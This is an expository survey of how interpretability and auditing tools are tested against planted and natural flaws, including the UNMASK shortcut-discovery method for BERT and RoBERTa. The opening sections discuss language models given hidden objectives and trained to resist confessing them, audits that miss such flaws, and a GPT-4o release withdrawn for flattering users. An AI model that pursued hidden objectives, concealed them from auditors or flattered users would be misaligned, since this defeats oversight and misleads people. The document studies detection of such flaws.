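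They planted three objectives in versions of Mistral and Qwen, two open models: promoting an invented dessert, defending Ptolemy's astronomy and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody deity. They then ranked the second autoencoder's latents by how much more active they were in texts that showed the objective than in ordinary ones. A latent for the planted objective came first in all six sets of runs, three for each model. Subtracting the directions of the top six latents while the model was writing reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of the test answers to none. This is good evidence that the model used those directions.

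On Mistral, Wu and Che compared the atlas with two standard methods that they retrained for each flawed model: an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and an autoencoder trained on the flawed model and Llama together. The best relevant latent ranked 12th on average with the ordinary autoencoder and 9th with the jointly trained one. Neither method ranked the objective first, but an investigator who read the top 20 latents would often have seen it.

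The test was also easier than a blinded audit. To rank the latents, Wu and Che needed texts in which the objective was already visible, so they had to know which prompts would reveal it. Their controls were harmless prompts given to the same flawed models. They did not measure false alarms on unmodified models, where some latent would also rank first and might look suspicious.

### What passing an audit would show

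An auditor who has found every planted flaw in a test can still miss a natural problem in a new model, because the problem may take a form that nobody planted. Finding nothing wrong with the new model therefore does not show that it is sound.

Suppose that 20% of new models have a serious natural flaw, and that an auditor finds 96% of planted flaws and never mistakes a sound model for a flawed one. If the auditor finds natural flaws at the same rate, about 1% of the models that pass are flawed. Now suppose that only half of natural flaws resemble the planted ones, and that the auditor finds 96% of those but only 10% of the others. It then finds 53% of all natural flaws, and about 11% of the models that pass are flawed.

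Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues point out that planting tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and label. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its internal activity, while natural problems may be more spread out. Wu and Che planted objectives that were absent from the atlas's four reference models. A fault shared by all four would count as normal in the atlas, so the second autoencoder would probably miss it.

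Sheshadri and colleagues found a fault in their own models that they had not planted. Some models kept writing after finishing an answer and produced the user's next message as well. A scan for unplanned behaviours found this in 20% of 11,060 audit transcripts, nearly all from models trained in one particular way. The cause was a mistake in the training data, which the researchers corrected before repeating their experiments. An agent that correctly reported this fault would have received no credit on the benchmark.

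In a comment on Marks's proposal, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises the related worry that the test models may differ so much from the most dangerous cases that improving the scores achieves little. Current models hide information poorly, so questioning them works well, but Greenblatt doesn't expect questioning to work on the models that matter most.

Marks answers the general problem by arguing that known cases are still the best way to compare tools. Planted flaws let researchers measure recall as well as precision, and see whether a change to a tool helps. This works as long as a tool that does better on planted flaws usually does better on natural ones too, even if the natural ones are harder to find.

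AuditBench gives some reason to doubt even that, because the ranking of the tools depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour. On models that learned it from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing, tools that look inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With stronger training, the same tools did worse than ordinary chat. On the hardest type of model, 9 of 12 tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A comparison that used only the easiest type would have favoured tools that fail on the others.

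Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, expects most methods to succeed either almost always or almost never on a given test model. In a comment on the same proposal, Roger therefore argues that researchers should focus more on building models on which existing methods fail, and less on whether a tool raises the success rate from 50% to 60%.

Marks also warns against relying on planted flaws alone, since researchers could end up with tools that work only on test models. One suggestion is to audit released models, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users, and to use the problems found after release as the answer key. This key would contain natural problems, but only those that somebody had noticed.

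## Tests on classifiers trained on ordinary data

For a classifier without planted features, researchers can use shortcuts documented by earlier work as a partial answer key. Pezeshkpour and colleagues took 100 film reviews that contained numerical ratings and counted how often each method ranked a number from 1 to 10 among its top five tokens. Integrated gradients did so in 78% of reviews and the plain gradient in 64%, while random ranking would do so in 1.7%. The best of their own methods, which also search the training texts, reached 99%.

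These percentages may not measure recall, because a method that ranked the rating sixth may have been right in many of the reviews where deleting the rating didn't change the prediction. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also found that deleting the rating changed only 9% of the predictions, while switching it to the opposite extreme changed 38%.

The second documented shortcut tested comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Classifiers tend to answer "follows" when the two sentences share most of their words. Ordinary salience methods can't easily reveal this shortcut, because in the test pairs every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. One of the combined methods highlighted a shared word in the most relevant training example in 72% of cases, compared with 17% for random choice.

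Recall over all the features a classifier uses can't be measured without a complete list of them. Recall on documented shortcuts is probably an overestimate, since earlier researchers documented the ones they could find.

Precision is hard to measure because people can judge only part of what makes a reported feature correct. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), annotators judged which of a method's top 50 tokens were shortcuts, and the share they accepted counted as the method's precision. They saw every sentence containing each token and agreed fairly well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they could judge only whether a token would be a bad reason for a prediction, not whether the classifier relied on it.

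Researchers can also score a method against the classifier's own answers. *Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that return only a label, with no documentation of what it means. Its method collects sentences to represent each label, and on average the classifier gave about 92% of them the expected label, which measures something like precision. To improve coverage, the method favours sentences that are far apart in meaning, but these can still miss an important part of what the label covers.

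### Removing a reported feature

A more direct way to test whether a classifier uses a reported feature is to change the feature and run the classifier again. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did this with a hate-speech classifier for tweets, after their methods had highlighted words and punctuation with no obvious connection to hate speech. Masking the word "white" changed 33% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, and masking "you" changed 14%. Masking a random token changed only 1.8%, so damage to the text alone does not explain the effect.

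To avoid testing a classifier on damaged texts, *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) proposes masking the supposedly important tokens and retraining the classifier. However, the retrained classifier is a different model and may learn to use clues that the original did not.

Rewriting a text to test a model keeps the text natural. To test whether a reading-comprehension model relied on the form of a question, Pezeshkpour and colleagues changed "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X different from Y?" This should have changed every answer, but only 23% of the answers changed.

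### How UNMASK works

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) combines automatic discovery with an editing test. The paper applies this method to BERT and to RoBERTa, a successor trained on more text. Its main dataset is MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference.

First, GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a short code expression that is true or false for any pair. For example, one expression is true if the first sentence contains "always", "all" or "every" and the second contains "never", "none" or "no". A program can then find every pair with the pattern, without a judge having to interpret a description.

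On MNLI this produced 625 candidates. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code against the descriptions, and GPT-4o repaired faulty expressions. Removing duplicates and code that still failed left 172 patterns.

UNMASK then tests whether each pattern is associated with a label, using the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A pattern must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a significance test that corrects for the large number of patterns. It must then pass again on the held-out 30% of the data. UNMASK ranks the patterns that pass by odds ratio, by how many of the label's examples contain them and by how reliably they indicate the label, and keeps the top ten.

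UNMASK next screens the patterns with a test on the trained classifier that takes little compute. For a pattern associated with "contradiction", it takes pairs that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, and checks whether the classifier wrongly predicts "contradiction" more often than it does when the pattern is absent. All ten MNLI patterns passed this screen with both classifiers.

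Finally, GPT-4o edits the texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended answer. For each accepted edit, the method computes

shift = probability of the associated label after the edit − probability before it

A pattern counts as used if the average shift is below −3 percentage points and is statistically significant at the 1% level.

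### Results on inference and toxicity data

BERT used nine of the ten MNLI patterns and RoBERTa used six. The verdicts were the same in all three training runs of each model. The table lists six of the ten patterns.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Texts edited | Average shift (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
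| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| Absolute words in both, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

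A high odds ratio in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses the pattern, as Ravuru and Srivastava conclude, but the last row, which they base this on, is poor evidence for it. The pattern's average shift is larger than that of two patterns that BERT was judged to use, but 27 texts were too few to establish significance. If the true effect were as large as the measured one, a test of this size would detect it only about 15% of the time at the 1% level. The odds ratio is also very uncertain. The published figures imply that the pattern occurred in about six of the 1,500 held-out pairs, five of them contradictions, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 1.2 to 86.

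The fourth row is more convincing. On the same 78 edited texts, BERT's probability fell by about 7 points, while RoBERTa's barely changed. The correlation in the data is the same for both models, so only a test on the models could have found this difference.

UNMASK recovered all three kinds of shortcut that the researchers treat as established for this task: shared words, negation and differences in length. This is weaker evidence of discovery than it sounds, because the instructions to GPT-4o include word overlap and length ratios as examples of what an expression may compute, and its training data may have described all three shortcuts. Three of the ten patterns are versions of word overlap and six involve negation or absolute words, so removing duplicates would leave closer to three findings than ten.

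The second dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled for toxicity and annotated for mentions of eight identity groups. Classifiers often learn to treat such mentions as signs of toxicity. UNMASK had no access to the annotations, but six of its ten patterns contained identity words, and together they covered every group except "male" and "female". The ten words most strongly associated with toxicity by a single-word statistic were all insults and covered none of the groups.

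Recall on the annotated groups was 0.75, but the annotations don't list everything the classifier uses. Three other patterns, including frequent use of "you", had no counterpart in the annotations. Both classifiers passed the editing test for all ten patterns. But when a comment contained several patterns, the edits removed them together, so a drop attributed to removing a religious word could be partly due to removing an insult. In a stricter version of the test that removed one pattern at a time, BERT used nine of the ten.

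Ravuru and Srivastava also tested the discovery step by checking whether correcting for the reported patterns improved the classifier. They measured accuracy on the combination of identity group and label where the classifier was least accurate. With one correction method, UNMASK's patterns raised BERT's accuracy on this measure from 59% to 72%, compared with 65% for the single-word statistic. With another, the single-word statistic reached 69% and UNMASK 66%. This kind of test is useful to a developer, but its results depend on the correction method as well as on the features found.

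### Does a sentiment classifier use sentiment words?

The statistical stage selected ten patterns from each of two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, such as the presence of "terrible" or "brilliant". There were enough texts to test five of the patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB. BERT was judged to use none of those tested. The average shifts were about −0.3 points on SST-2 and −0.7 points on IMDB.

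Ravuru and Srivastava call this the correct outcome. Sentiment words express what the classifier is meant to detect, so they are not shortcuts, and a sound test should return nothing. In an appendix, they go further and describe these words as correlations that the models have learned to ignore.

The near-zero shift doesn't support that stronger claim, because the edits were designed to preserve the label. If an edit removes the word "terrible" from a negative review but keeps the review negative, something else in it must still express a negative opinion. A classifier that depends heavily on sentiment words would then give the same answer. IMDB reviews also average 231 tokens, so many contain other sentiment words.

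Their own toxicity results are hard to reconcile with the idea that words expressing the label should have no effect. "Idiot" and "stupid" express toxicity much as "terrible" expresses a negative opinion, yet removing such insults produced the largest shift, −67 points for BERT. Perhaps the classifier depended on particular insults and failed to recognise toxicity in other words. The edits may also have made the comments milder, even if still toxic. Whether a word expresses the label therefore does not determine the size of the shift.

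Another experiment suggests that the sentiment classifier does use information connected with these words. When the researchers erased the directions associated with the eight IMDB patterns from its internal activity, accuracy fell from 92% to 72%. They rightly note that this is a much coarser change than editing a few words and removes sentiment information in general, but the result still makes it unlikely that the classifier ignores the words.

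The result suggests that BERT does not depend on these particular words when the opinion stays the same. That is a good reason not to call them shortcuts, but it doesn't show how much the classifier uses them. The choice of edit can matter a lot. For film ratings, switching a rating to the opposite extreme changed far more predictions than deleting it. For sentiment words, researchers could mask the word without compensating for it, and mask random words as a comparison. They could also run the same label-preserving edits on a classifier with a planted neutral adjective. If the edits detected the adjective, researchers could at least rule out that "terrible" scored zero because the test finds nothing in film reviews.

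### What else an edit changes

UNMASK's code can confirm that an expression has become false, but not that the underlying feature is gone. In one published example, the second sentence stated that "neither" kind of temple could take a certain form because "no one" knew the style. The edited version instead uses "cannot" and "unknown", which are not on the method's list of negations, so the code counts the negation as removed. A classifier that responds to negation in general could react to both versions the same way, and the test would then underestimate how much the classifier uses negation.

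An edit can also change more than intended. In *RATE*, a study of reward models, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that a language model asked to change only the sentiment of a text also tends to correct typos, so the measured effect of sentiment includes the effect of better spelling. They therefore rewrite the text a second time, back to its original sentiment, and compare the two rewrites.

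Suppose a positive review full of typing errors scores 2.0. Its positive sentiment contributes 1.5 to that score, and correct spelling would add 1.0. Rewriting the review as negative also corrects the spelling, so the rewrite scores 2.0 − 1.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, and comparing it with the original gives an effect of only 0.5. Rewriting the negative version as positive again gives 3.0, and the difference between the two rewrites is the correct effect of 1.5.

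Reber and colleagues prove that this works on average if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect simply adds to that of sentiment. It would fail if, for example, the language model corrected more errors when making a text positive. UNMASK compares each original with a single edit, so its shifts include the effects of any unwanted changes. People checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the label and 98 removed the pattern, but they did not measure changes in length, tone or spelling.

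### Errors that can and cannot be counted

On ordinary data, the test of whether a classifier uses a pattern can be wrong, which makes the measured precision wrong too. A pattern can pass because the edit changed something else in the text, or fail because there were too few texts. These problems mostly disappear with a planted nonsense token such as "zeroa", because removing it doesn't change what a review means and the researcher knows in advance which label it should affect. DISCO avoids rewriting by inserting phrases into neutral texts, but that test can also be wrong.

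If we treat the editing test as correct, the patterns that UNMASK's statistical stage selects have a precision of 0.90 for BERT on MNLI, 0.60 for RoBERTa and zero on the film reviews. The precision of the final list is unknown because the same test was used to choose the patterns on it, so it can't also be used to score them.

Missed features are even harder to measure. UNMASK tried its edits on only ten of the 172 distinct MNLI candidates, so nobody knows how many of the other 162 BERT uses. Researchers could estimate this by testing a random sample of them. If BERT used a fifth of them, the list would be missing about 32 used patterns, and recall among the candidates would be 9/(9 + 32) = 0.22.

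Even that estimate would leave out any pattern GPT-4o didn't propose. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that topic and style can't be written as true-or-false expressions of this kind, so the method can't find them. On one part of a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of the 95 candidates passed the statistical tests. The researchers could not tell whether that part contained no such patterns or only ones their code could not express. If they had planted features in the data, they could have counted an empty list as a miss.

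Repeating the search with another model doesn't solve this. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with an open model, a judge found that the two searches shared eight of the ten selected patterns. That is good evidence that the results are stable, but both searches would miss the same shifts in topic or style.

### Do planted and natural shortcuts give the same ranking?

The tool that does best on planted features may not do best on natural ones, which would make planted tests much less useful for choosing a tool. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* warns that a model, and hence its explanations, may behave very differently on texts that contain planted shortcuts, though it considers tests that use such shortcuts the most valid of those it reviews.

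Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the same three tools on film ratings and in their small study with students.

| Tool | Ratings among the top five tokens | Planted features named by students |
|---|---|---|
| Influential training texts | 0% | 4% |
| Integrated gradients | 78% | 32% |
| Influential training texts with important words highlighted | 98% | 47% |

The three tools rank in the same order in both columns. With so few tools, this would happen by chance one time in six. The columns also measure different things, since a tool can highlight a word that a person then overlooks.

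In 2025, after their test on planted actors' names, Eshuijs and colleagues ran HTA, LIME and integrated gradients on film reviews without planted names. HTA and LIME each ranked 29 common sentiment words among the top five, compared with 16 for integrated gradients. HTA and LIME were also level, and integrated gradients last, in the AUROC results for planted names.

HTA and LIME differed, however, on a natural shortcut. In a review ending "Rating: 4/10", HTA gave its highest score to "10", whereas LIME gave its highest to "vampire" and hardly any weight to the rating. LIME's good performance on planted names therefore didn't guarantee that it would highlight a rating. But this is one of a handful of examples, and the researchers did not change the rating to check whether GPT-2 had used it in that review, so LIME may have been right to give the rating little weight.

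HypotheSAEs came first among methods that explain data in the tests on known topics, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* also compares it with the same methods on ordinary data. Across news headlines, political speeches and restaurant reviews, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were statistically significant predictors of the outcome, compared with at most 24 for any other method. However, a significant hypothesis can be obvious or repeat another one, and the count doesn't measure what each method missed.

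None of these studies both ranks several tools by the same measure on planted and natural shortcuts and confirms, for each text, that the classifier used the natural ones. The ratings in the film reviews would suit such a test. Researchers could reverse the rating in each review, keep the reviews whose prediction changed, and compute precision@k for the rating tokens as Bastings and colleagues did for "zeroa".
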